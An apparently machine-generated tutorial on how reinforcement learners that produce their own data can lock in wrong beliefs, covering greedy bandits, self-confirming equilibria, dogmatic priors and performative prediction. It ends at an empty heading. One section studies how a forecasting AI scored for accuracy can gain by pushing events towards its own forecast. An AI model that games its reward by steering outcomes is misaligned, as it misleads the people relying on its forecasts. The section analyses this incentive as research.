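# Feedback loops in reinforcement learning when a learner generates its own training data

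## How a learner produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated road or a conversation, and receives numerical scores for what happens. Training then changes its behaviour to raise the scores. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) lists results of this approach, including world-class play at Go, chess and poker, simulation-trained controllers for real machines, and language models tuned to human preferences.

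In most other kinds of machine learning, people assemble the training data beforehand. A reinforcement learner gathers its data by acting, so its behaviour affects what it learns next, and what it learns changes its behaviour. This loop often corrects mistakes, because acting on a wrong prediction tends to produce evidence against it, a process known as corrective feedback. But the loop can also preserve a mistake. If a learner wrongly concludes that a good action is bad, it stops taking that action and collects no data that would show the action to be good.

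### The basic terms, with a delivery robot

For example, a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer. It can take the street or go through the park, and it loses 1 point for the battery it drains on the first leg of either route. The street leads straight to the customer, and delivering that way earns 6 points. In the park, the robot chooses between a gravel path, which makes the delivery late and earns 3 points, and a footbridge, which makes it early and earns 11.

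The depot, the street and the park are the *states*, the situations the learner can be in. Leaving the depot by the street is an *action*, and so is crossing the bridge. The points are *rewards*, and one trip from depot to customer is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. From the depot, the return is −1 + 6 = 5 by the street, 2 by the park and the gravel path, and 10 by the park and the bridge.

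Many tasks also shrink rewards that come late. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from time *t* is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ below 1, the sum stays finite for bounded rewards even if the task never ends, and quicker solutions score higher. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ is 0.99 and a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The robot's trips last two steps, so γ can be 1.

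A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A *value function* predicts the total future reward from a state, or from an action in a state, assuming the learner follows a given policy afterwards. The value of a state therefore depends on the policy. For example, the park is worth 3 to a robot that always takes the gravel path, 11 to one that always takes the bridge, and 7 to one that tosses a coin to choose between them. The *greedy policy* always takes the action with the highest predicted value.

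The *visitation distribution*, the share of time a policy spends in each state, describes where the data come from. For episodic tasks, Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, define a state's share as the expected number of steps in that state divided by the expected length of an episode. A robot that tosses a coin at the depot to choose between the street and the park spends half its steps at the depot, a quarter in the street and a quarter in the park. If it switches to choosing the street every time, it spends half its steps at the depot and half in the street, and its new data no longer include the park.

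*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) applies the same terms to language models: the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. A complete sampled answer is an episode, which practitioners usually call a rollout. Like the robot, a language model that trains on its own scored answers produces its own training data, but it has far more possible states and actions.

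### Once round the loop

Suppose the robot starts with a guess at the return from each action in each state and always chooses the action with the highest predicted return. After every trip, it moves the prediction for each action it took halfway towards the return that followed.

| State and action | First guess | After trip 1 | After trip 2 | After trip 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
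| Depot: take the street | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| Depot: take the park | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 by the path, 10 by the bridge |
| Street: go on | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 6 |
| Park: gravel path | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Park: footbridge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

On the first trip, the robot predicts a return of 5 for the park and 4 for the street, and within the park it predicts a higher return for the path than for the bridge. It takes the path through the park and collects rewards of −1 and then 3. The return from the depot was 2, so the robot lowers its prediction for the park from 5 to 3.5. The return from the park onwards was 3, so it lowers its prediction for the path from 6 to 4.5. The street now has a higher prediction than the park, so the robot takes the street on the second trip, does slightly better than predicted, and raises its predictions for that route. It takes the street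 on every later trip.

Further trips make the two street estimates very accurate, but the other three never change again. The robot's predictions match its recent trips almost exactly, but it earns 5 points a trip when it could earn 10.

### What a fixed data set does differently

Supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, fits a model to examples labeled with the right answer. For example, a model might learn to predict points from the route using a log of 300 deliveries, a hundred by each route. If the model at first wrongly predicts 4 for the bridge, the hundred bridge trips are still in the log on the next pass, and the error shrinks. However bad the model's predictions are, they don't change which examples come next. A log can have gaps, and if nobody ever crossed the bridge, the model can't learn about it from the log. But that gap existed before training began,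 and the model's mistakes can't widen it.

In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) compare a simulator in reinforcement learning to the data set in supervised learning, since each limits what there is to learn from. In a simulator, however, the policy determines which of the possible experiences the learner has. They give the example of a virtual assistant that shops online. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it goes there more often, gathers more data about Amazon's pages and becomes better at using them. This raises its rewards there, and eventually it visits no other shop, not even those with better prices.

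This problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues point out that a supervised model falls into the same loop once its owners retrain it on data that its outputs have influenced, as happens with recommendation and lending systems. The loop depends on whether predictions affect later data.

### On-policy and off-policy data

*On-policy* data come from the policy being trained. *Off-policy* data come from any other policy, such as an earlier version of the learner, a human expert, or a separate program that acts at random. Strictly on-policy methods discard their data after each update and collect a new batch, which is wasteful. Off-policy methods typically keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that drops the oldest entries as new ones come in, and train on samples drawn from it.

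Off-policy data can break the loop, but only if the other policy visited states that the learner's policy does not reach. A courier's log that included bridge trips would correct the robot within a few updates. The robot's own replay buffer would not, because none of its earlier versions crossed the bridge either. Jaeger and Geiger note that such buffers tend to overrepresent states near the start at first and high-reward episodes later. Reweighting the data does not help either. Importance sampling, a standard correction, scales each example by the ratio of the current policy's probability of taking the action to that of the policy that collected it. This requires the collecting policy to have had some chance of taking the action, and the robot's buffer contains no bridge trips to reweight.

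### Shared parameters and borrowed targets

A table with one entry per action works for a map of three states. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, and for problems of that size programs rely on *function approximation*: a formula with adjustable parameters, nowadays usually a neural network, computes the prediction from a description of the state. Because all states share the parameters, learning in one state changes the predictions for others. That is how a program can judge a position it has never met. It also means that the predictions usually can't be right everywhere at once, and training has to settle whose errors count. The usual on-policy objective, as Young and Sutton write it, is to minimise

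Σ_s μ_π(s) · (v̂(s) − v_π(s))²

where v̂ is the prediction, v_π the true value under policy π, and μ_π the visitation distribution. Errors count in proportion to visits. Suppose the robot had to use a single number for both the street and the park, took the street on nine trips out of ten, and always chose the gravel path when in the park. The true values are 6 and 3, and the best single number is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7. That is off by 0.3 in the street and by 2.7 in the park.

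*Bootstrapping* means training a value prediction towards a target that itself contains another value prediction. The robot in the table waited until the end of each trip to learn its return. It could instead have updated on entering the park, by adding the reward just received to its current prediction for the best action there. Q-learning, a widely used method, does this with the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where Q is the predicted value of an action, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in it. The learner gets something from every step and need not see how the episode ends. But errors travel. With the figures in the table after the first trip, the park's best action stands at 4.5, so the target for "take the park" is −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, when the path really gives 2 from the depot and the bridge gives 10. The targets also shift whenever the network changes,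 and for that reason, Jaeger and Geiger explain, practitioners often compute them from a copy of the network that they refresh only now and then. (Jiang and colleagues call their shopping assistant's trouble the "bootstrap problem", which is a different use of the word. It refers to the data loop and can arise without any bootstrapped targets.)

### Two ways the loop fails

A wrong prediction can survive because the learner never does what would refute it. The robot avoids the bridge because of its prediction of 4 there, and trips by the street never test that prediction. A prediction is *self-confirming* when it leads to behaviour whose results never contradict it, whether or not a better policy exists. Overestimates don't last as long, because they attract the learner to the action that exposes them. A learner can also nearly stop learning about a whole state, called a *starved state*,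 because its current policy rarely takes it there and so produces little training signal. This can happen even when the policy is good under ordinary conditions. If roadworks close the street after a year, the robot enters the park with predictions left over from its first trip.

The two failures can make each other worse. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) describes how this happens in methods that alternate between estimating a policy's value by simulation and using those estimates to improve the policy. Simulating the current policy produces few samples of the states it is unlikely to reach, so the estimates for those states may be badly wrong. The improvement step then uses those estimates to decide whether the new policy should visit those states. Bertsekas adds that the problem is worst when the environment is deterministic or nearly so, because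 few states are then reachable from a given start. The robot's map is an example, because no chance event ever pushes the robot onto the bridge.

### Why learners train on their own data anyway

Training on somebody else's data has a serious weakness when the task is a series of decisions, because the learner's mistakes can lead it into situations the data doesn't cover. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of expert drivers. The experts stay near the centre of the lane, so the recordings hardly ever show a car that has drifted and needs to recover. When the network makes a small mistake and drifts, its input is unlike anything in its training data, so it steers worse and drifts further until it leaves the road. The usual remedy is to let the network collect data by driving, normally in simulation, so that the training set includes its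 own mistakes and their consequences. In this respect, a visitation distribution that follows the policy is an advantage, because it concentrates training on the situations the learner will meet.

Self-generated data are also plentiful. When a program can compute the reward, no one has to label the data, and according to Jiang and colleagues, simulators running in parallel produce billions of samples within a few hours. However, a simulator may differ from the world it imitates. A learner that gathers its own experience can find solutions that no human recording contains, which Jaeger and Geiger count as one of the main advantages over supervised learning.

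A learner can avoid the loop by acting at random throughout, so that no prediction steers the data. The delivery robot could do this and still keep these benefits, but the approach fails in longer tasks because random actions seldom lead far from the start. A program that plays random chess moves against a grandmaster-level opponent loses practically every game, and if every game ends in the same score, no move looks better than any other. Jaeger and Geiger argue that acting on current predictions is useful even when nobody cares about the rewards earned during training, because it takes the learner back to promising states, from which *exploration*, meaning actions taken for the information they give and not for their predicted reward, can reach something new. Young and Sutton grant that training on a fixed distribution of states may also soften the problems they describe, but they object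 that the fixed policy supplying the data can then limit how good the learner becomes.

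## Why an underestimated choice may never be tried again

The delivery robot avoided the footbridge because its initial guess about it was wrong. But even without a wrong initial guess, a little bad luck in the first few trials can make a learner avoid a good option. In a small problem, one can calculate exactly how often that happens.

### A calculation with two options

Suppose a learner chooses again and again between two options. Option A always pays 0.5, and the learner knows this. Option B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, so it is worth 0.6 on average, but the learner doesn't know that. It tries B once. From then on it chooses B as long as B's average payoff so far is at least 0.5, and otherwise it takes A. (Researchers call a problem like this, with options but no changing states, a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine, and they call each option an *arm*.)

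Let S be the number of B's successes minus the number of its failures. B's average is at least 0.5 exactly when S is at least 0. S starts at 0, and each trial of B raises it by 1 with probability 0.6 or lowers it by 1 with probability 0.4. The first time S reaches −1, the learner switches to A. It then gets no new results from B, so S stays at −1 and the learner never tries B again.

Write h for the chance that S ever falls one step below where it is now. With probability 0.4 it does so on the next trial. With probability 0.6 it first rises by one, and then it has to fall by one twice, which has probability h². So

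h = 0.4 + 0.6 h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. Because S rises by 0.2 per trial on average, a fall is not certain, so h = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. This means that two in three learners permanently abandon the better option.

Most learners that abandon the better choice do so early. In 40 per cent of all cases, the first trial fails and the learner gives up immediately. In another 9.6 per cent, it gives up after one success followed by two failures. Learners that give up do so after five trials on average, and from then on they permanently earn an average of 0.5 a step instead of 0.6.

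### Overestimates get tested

If B instead yields 1 only 40 per cent of the time, A is the better option. A learner whose first trial of B succeeds has seen an average of 1 and badly overestimates B, so it keeps choosing B. S now falls by 0.2 per trial on average and is certain to reach −1 eventually. This takes five trials on average, including learners whose first trial fails. Each trial yields 0.1 less on average than choosing A, so a learner loses an average of half a point finding out that B is worse, whereas one that wrongly rejects a good B loses that much every five steps, indefinitely.

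This asymmetry also makes learners' estimates too low on average. Of many learners who face the good B, a third keep trying it and correctly estimate its value as 0.6. The rest stop trying it with averages such as 0, 1/3 or 2/5. The mean final estimate is about 0.31, roughly half the true value, even though every learner recorded and averaged its payoffs correctly.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. They argued that learning from experience produces a bias against risky and novel alternatives, so people and organisations can look risk-averse without disliking risk. They also found that slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias but keeps the learner longer with options that are poor. The calculation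 above shows the same tradeoff. If the learner waits until failures outnumber successes by three, the chance of losing the good B drops to (2/3)³, about 30 per cent, but dropping a bad B takes fifteen trials on average instead of five.

The bias can appear even if a learner never avoids an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an animal that searches for the plant it thinks more nourishing but still samples some of the other kind when it comes across it on the way. In his numerical example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 2/12, or about 0.17, after the ten extra samples, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after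 the one extra sample. Bad first impressions therefore keep more weight, and the expected final average is −0.141 even though the true mean is 0. With a standard deviation of 5 it is −0.705, which helps to explain why the bias is largest for risky options.

Denrell proved that, for any payoff distribution, the final average is too low on average if the second sample's size increases with the first average. Nie, Tian and colleagues proved a related result for adaptive experiments in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017). When a clinical trial assigns more patients to the treatments that look promising early on, each treatment's average observed effect tends to understate its true effect. This bias fades as data accumulate if the learner keeps sampling every option, but it becomes permanent for any option it stops sampling.

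### When greedy learners get stuck

A larger sample at the start reduces the risk of abandoning a good choice but does not remove it. Suppose the learner has to try B ten times before it may apply its rule. All ten trials fail only about once in 10,000 cases, yet the learner still has a 41 per cent chance of permanently abandoning B, even though B is good, because B's average only has to fall below 0.5 once, at the tenth trial or later. After 100 compulsory trials, the probability is still about 3.5 per cent.

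*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. Its setting is a website where each customer reads all earlier reviews of two products, buys the one that looks better and adds a review. Nobody experiments for the benefit of later customers, so together they behave like one greedy learner. When the two products differ in quality by less than about 1/√N₀, where N₀ is the number of initial samples, the probability of failure shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/√N₀. That is far slower than the exponential decline in the familiar argument for failure, which supposes that every initial sample of the better product was bad. Customers who mark down a product because it has few reviews fail at least about as often as those who don't.

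Unlike in these examples, a learner can often infer something about one option from another. A shop that sells umbrellas at one price, for instance, learns something about demand at nearby prices. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when such connections keep a greedy learner from getting stuck on a worse option. They assume that the learner knows a finite set of candidate reward functions, each assigning an average payoff to every option, and that one of them is true. After each round, the learner picks the candidate that best fits its data and takes the option with the highest average payoff under that candidate.

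A *decoy* is a wrong candidate that correctly predicts the payoff of the arm it ranks best, although that arm is not really the best. In the opening example, A really pays 0.5 and B pays 0.6. A candidate in which A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.4 is a decoy, because it recommends A and A then pays exactly what it predicts. If the learner knew that the two averages add up to 1.1, this decoy would be ruled out, because A's payoff of 0.5 would imply that B pays 0.6. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem *self-identifiable* if it has no decoy. In such a problem, knowing the true average payoff of any inferior arm is enough to show that the arm is inferior.

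The theorem concerns *regret*, the total reward a learner loses by not always taking the best arm. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy learner's expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of time, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If there is a decoy, and the learner starts with one sample of each arm, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy arm in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. The learner gets stuck in this way when, by chance, the starting samples of the other arms resemble the decoy's predictions and the average payoff of the decoy arm stays close to its true value.

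Decoys can exist even when a learner generalises from one arm to another. Suppose a shop designs a leaflet with two features, each present (+1) or absent (−1), and its payoff is 0.6 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. A leaflet with both features earns 0.8. A learner that believes the weights are 0.2 and −0.2 includes the first feature and leaves out the second. It expects 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and receives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Its predictions are correct for every leaflet it sends, even though both weights are wrong. Slivkins and colleagues proved that almost all problems with linear payoffs of this kind have decoys, and found the same for polynomial payoffs and for payoffs required only to change gradually from one arm to the next.

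Greedy learning does better when circumstances vary from round to round. A news site that recommends articles sees a different reader each time, and the best article depends on the reader. With linear payoffs and sufficiently diverse readers, no decoy exists, because differences among readers give the learner varied data even though it doesn't explore deliberately. Slivkins and colleagues note that greedy methods have had mixed results in large-scale experiments, doing well in some settings. They also show that greedy learning is reliable only on easy problems, meaning those where any algorithm succeeds if it stops taking an arm once the data have shown it to be inferior.

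Their result extends to reinforcement learning in episodes, where each "arm" is a whole policy and the data include everything that happened during each episode. The theorem guarantees that the probability of failure is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where K is the number of arms and Γ is the smallest difference between the decoy and another candidate on any arm where they disagree. With ten arms and a Γ of 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, so the guaranteed probability is tiny, and the theorem does not show that failure is frequent in every such problem. The true probability can be far larger; in the opening calculation it is two-thirds.

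### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists had described where such a process can settle long before, in game theory. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) defined a *self-confirming equilibrium* as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way. Players can still be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently, whereas in the more familiar Nash equilibrium they are right about that too.

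For a single learner, the definition has two conditions. The action must be best given the belief, and the belief must fit all the data that the action produces. The robot that always takes the street satisfies both, and so does a learner that has settled on option A. (A learner that always chooses the good B and has measured its value correctly satisfies them too. In tasks with several steps, a prediction may also be accurate only because of what the learner does afterwards.)

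For example, an urn holds 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow. A gambler knows that there are 90 balls in these three colours, but not how many there are of each. In every round she bets on a colour, someone draws a ball and puts it back, and she receives 1 euro if she guessed right. She learns whether she won, but not which colour came up if she lost.

Suppose she always bets on green. In the long run she wins 35 bets in 90, or about 39 per cent, and correctly concludes that there are 35 green balls. The other 55 are black or yellow, but her results don't show how many there are of each. If she expects about 28 black and 27 yellow, green looks like her best bet, and no later result will give her a reason to switch. Any expectation between 20 and 35 black balls would also keep her betting on green. But black would win half the time, so she earns about 0.11 euros a round less on average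 than if she bet on black.

Whether she can discover a mistake also depends on which colour she keeps betting on. If she always bet on yellow, she would find that it wins one time in nine. The remaining 80 balls have only two colours, so at least one of those has 40 or more, and she could work out that yellow is a mistake without ever betting on anything else. If she always bet on black, she would learn that no other colour can do better, since black makes up half the urn. Only betting on green could leave her unaware that another colour is better. Even then, she would find out if she saw each ball, because she would learn about all three colours whichever one she bet on.

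Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguish this trap from false beliefs caused by a *misspecified* model, which rules out the truth from the start. The gambler's hypotheses include the true urn, and a run of bets on black would give her the data she lacks to identify it. In one of their examples of misspecification, a learner observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only four probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With enough tosses it becomes convinced of 0.6, the closest of the four, and further tosses can't correct the error.

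### Optimal learners that stop testing

The learners so far act on their best current estimate and ignore how uncertain it is. A *Bayesian* learner accounts for uncertainty by starting with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis, and revising these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Suppose its prior gives equal probability to B succeeding 60 per cent of the time and 40 per cent of the time. Each success multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.6/0.4 = 3/2, and each failure multiplies them by 2/3. When S reaches −1, the odds are 2 to 3, so the higher rate has a probability of 0.4. The expected reward from another trial of B is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is less than the 0.5 from A.

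A Bayesian learner that maximises only its expected next reward therefore behaves like the simple rule, if it chooses B when the two options have equal expected rewards. It also abandons a good B with probability 2/3, even though it still assigns a 40 per cent probability to B being better when it does so.

A more patient learner has a reason to continue, since a trial that costs a little now may reveal an option worth using for a long time. Suppose it plans perfectly with a discount factor γ. Its best policy is to try B until failures outnumber successes by some number m, and then to take A for ever. To find m, let T be the number of trials until S first falls by one. Write u for the expected value of γ^T if B is good, and w for its expected value if B is bad. The reasoning that gave the equation for h now gives

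u = γ(0.4 + 0.6u²) and w = γ(0.6 + 0.4w²)

A fall of m steps discounts later rewards by u^m or w^m on average. Compared with always taking A, the learner gains 0.1 per trial if B is good and loses 0.1 per trial if B is bad, and it considers the two equally likely. Its expected gain is therefore

0.05 (w^m − u^m) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, u is about 0.489 and w about 0.734. The difference w^m − u^m is 0.245 for m = 1, 0.299 for m = 2 and 0.278 for m = 3, so the learner should stop when failures outnumber successes by two. The same calculation for other discount factors gives the following results.

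| Discount factor γ | Lead of failures at which the optimal learner stops | Chance that it abandons a good B for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 8.8% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1.2% |

A more patient learner makes this mistake less often, but no discount factor below 1 rules it out. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. With some probability, the learner takes the best action only a finite number of times, even if it keeps choosing forever. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) found this for a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how many customers will buy at each. Even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the demand completely.

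Given its beliefs and objective, the learner is right to stop trying B. More trials would find some good options, but they would also lose more reward when B is bad, and the optimal policy balances the two. The learner's beliefs are also unbiased on average. Among Bayesian learners that care only about the next reward, half face a bad B, and all of these give up on it. Two thirds of those facing a good B give up as well. So five in six end with a probability of 0.4 that B is good, and one in six become practically certain that it is. The average is still 0.5, although most learners end up less favourable to B than they began. Denrell proved that the same pattern holds for normally distributed payoffs and priors when better impressions lead to larger samples. The average belief of Bayesian learners stays at the prior mean, but more than half of them end below it.

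*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether it helps if each learner stays long enough to benefit from its own experiments. In its model, each person makes a few consecutive choices after seeing the results of everyone before them. For example, people might try several prompts on an AI system and share what worked. Each person plans their own choices optimally, so they experiment when it benefits them within their own short episode, and these experiments could accumulate over thousands of people.

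If two options have fixed but unknown payoffs, and each person makes two choices and keeps the better result, the first person tries both and everyone afterwards knows which is better. But when payoffs are random and each attempt carries a small penalty, Banihashem and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of choices per person, there is a positive probability that people give up on the better option after a limited number of trials. This holds whether people care about the sum of their results, the best or the worst. Once the better option's past results look bad enough, another test isn't worth the penalty to anyone with only a few choices left to make.

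### Dogmatic priors

Besides impatience, an ideal reasoner may stop testing because its prior makes every untested action look ruinous. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that this can happen to AIXI, an idealised learner that Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI's prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. A bad prior can persist even though AIXI never gives the true environment a probability of zero, because AIXI may never take the actions that would produce the correcting data.

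They call the prior that prevents this *dogmatic*. Let π be any policy that a computer program can carry out, such as "always take option A". Let ξ be an ordinary prior of AIXI's kind, and let V be the future reward that ξ predicts for following π, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem states that for any ε above 0 there is another prior of the same kind, ξ′. Whenever the learner has followed π up to now and V is greater than ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one under ξ′.

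The proof builds an imaginary environment, ν, that behaves just as ξ predicts as long as the learner follows π. After the first departure from π, it pays 0 for ever. The new prior mixes the two:

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

While the learner follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can change the learner's probability for ν. It stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is about 95 per cent when ε is 0.05. The learner therefore gives departing from π about a 95 per cent chance of being worth nothing and a 5 per cent chance of being worth at most 1, for an expected value below 0.05. As long as it expects more than 0.05 from π, it keeps to π, however much better another policy might be. It departs only if it comes to expect almost nothing from π.

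Leike and Hutter contrast this with pure prediction. If a program with a prior of this kind only has to predict a fixed, computable sequence of digits, a bad choice of prior causes a limited number of extra errors, because the program sees the next digit whatever it predicted. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but in general not the results of actions it doesn't take, so the bias in its prior can last forever.

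The construction is deliberately extreme, and Leike and Hutter describe such priors as the product of unlucky or adversarial choices. The theorem doesn't show that a sensibly chosen prior would behave this way. But AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to describe environments, and Leike and Hutter point out that nobody has found an agreed way to choose that language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a version of the theorem for a wider range of settings, in which every possible environment is paired with another that behaves identically until the learner departs from π, then punishes it.

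*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes added exploration as a way to alleviate the problem, and confidence bonuses and forced trials do the same in simpler settings like the choice between A and B. Testing B loses at most half a point. In an environment that really does penalize departures permanently, a single test would lose all future reward, and the learner can't find out whether it is in such an environment without taking that risk.

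## Predictions made true by the learner's own behaviour

The delivery robot's prediction for the footbridge was false, and a single crossing would have shown this. An accurate prediction can also keep a learner away from the best course of action. This happens when the prediction correctly accounts for later mistakes that the learner would stop making if it practised.

### Staying or going

Suppose a learner can "stay", which pays 1 and ends the episode, or "go", which leads to a second state. There the right action pays 3 and the wrong one pays 0. If the learner goes with probability p and then acts rightly with probability q, its expected reward is

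J = (1 − p) + 3pq

Always going and then choosing the right action earns 3. But if the learner's probability q of choosing the right action after going is 0.1, going earns only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average. A prediction of 0.3 for "go" is then correct, and a few test trips would tend to confirm it.

The slopes of J show what a learner does if it adjusts p and q in whatever direction raises its expected reward:

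dJ/dp = 3q − 1 and dJ/dq = 3p

The first is negative as long as q is below 1/3, so the learner goes less and less often. The second is positive, so q rises, but the signal that raises it is proportional to p. The less often the learner goes, the more slowly it learns what to do after going. The low prediction therefore reduces visits to the second state, and the lack of experience there keeps the prediction low.

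Whether the learner ever recovers depends on how it updates. Suppose p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−b)), and the learner adjusts a and b by gradient ascent. This logistic function keeps both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The slopes are p(1 − p)(3q − 1) for a and 3p·q(1 − q) for b. The approximate results below use exact slopes, a step size of 0.1 and a starting q of 0.1.

| Starting p | Lowest p | Steps until q passes 1/3 | Steps until p climbs to 0.5 |
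|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 100 | 170 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 900 | 1,700 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 10,000 | 19,000 |

The learner always escapes, because p never reaches zero and q therefore never stops rising. But the delay grows roughly tenfold each time the starting p shrinks tenfold. For most of that time the expected reward is close to 1, and training looks finished. (Kakade and Langford's two-state plateau, which comes up later with rarely visited states, is similar.)

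Even exact gradient ascent can fail if p can reach zero. If the learner adjusts p and q directly and keeps them between 0 and 1, the quantity p² − (q − 1/3)² stays constant until one of them reaches a limit, apart from the effect of finite steps. Starting from p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, p reaches zero when q is only 0.21, and both probabilities then stop changing. A greedy learner sets p to zero immediately because staying is worth 1 and going is worth 0.3, so it never gets the practice that would make going worthwhile.

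The trap arises only if the learner's predictions are based on how it actually behaves. Q-learning values "go" by the action with the highest estimated value in the second state, so a Q-learner that had recorded the payoff of 3 there would start choosing "go". It would keep avoiding "go" only if it had never tried the action that pays 3 or had badly underestimated that action's value.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

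In the stay/go example, the prediction affects the outcome through the learner's own choices. A published forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts, by changing what other people choose. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would alter the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication.

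Their argument assumes only that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Let R(x) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces x, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. An accurate forecast is a *fixed point*, a value of x where R(x) = x. The graph of R starts on or above the diagonal at x = 0 and ends on or below it at x = 1, so because R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere.

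There may be several such points, and accuracy does not distinguish the good from the bad. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect one. If the AI announces a probability x, the true probability becomes

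f(x) = x − 1.5 (x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

A newspaper's forecast of a run on a bank is accurate once published if it is 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the frequency of runs that the last one produced. The forecast then drifts to 10 per cent if it started below 60, and to 90 per cent if it started above. Two newspapers that use the same method on the same bank can therefore end up with forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent, each matching its own records.

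A fixed point can also have little to do with the conditions the forecaster set out to measure. For example, a café might bake as many rolls as it expects to sell, burn one in a hundred, and sell all the rest to a long queue. It then forecasts that it will sell the same number the next day. Because it always sells out, its sales figures don't measure how many people wanted a roll. Each forecast is only 1 per cent too high, yet production halves in 69 days, and the only perfectly accurate forecast is zero.

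### Why rewarding accuracy may not produce accurate forecasts

Statisticians use *proper scoring rules* to reward accurate forecasts. These formulas give a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its true beliefs, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues studied the case where the report does affect the outcome.

If a forecast of x gives an event a probability of 0.3 + 0.5x, the only fixed point, where the forecast matches the resulting probability, is 60 per cent. The quadratic score, a standard proper scoring rule, is twice the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Its expected value in this example is 0.4 + 0.2x, so the best-scoring forecast is 100 per cent, although the event then happens only 80 per cent of the time. The forecaster gains more score by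 making the event easier to predict than it loses by exaggerating.

The error shrinks when the forecast has less influence on the event. If the probability is 0.45 + 0.25x, the fixed point is still 60 per cent, and the best-scoring forecast is 65 per cent for an event that then has a probability of 61.25 per cent. Some error nearly always remains because, at a fixed point, a slight misreport barely lowers the expected score if the event's probability is held constant, while the shift it causes in that probability usually raises the score in proportion to the misreport. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for randomly drawn smooth responses, under mild conditions, a forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never both accurate and score-maximising. For events with two outcomes, they constructed scoring rules that make the error as small as desired, but the stakes then vary enormously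 from one probability to another. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for events with three or more outcomes.

A forecaster that treats the outcome as given and only updates towards what it observes has no such incentive to exaggerate. Under suitable conditions it reaches a fixed point, but its starting point can determine which one, as with the bank. For forecasts of what would follow from each possible decision, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another remedy, scoring two or more forecasters only against each other. This makes the contest zero-sum, so none of them gains by influencing which decision is taken.

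### Stable and optimal are different things

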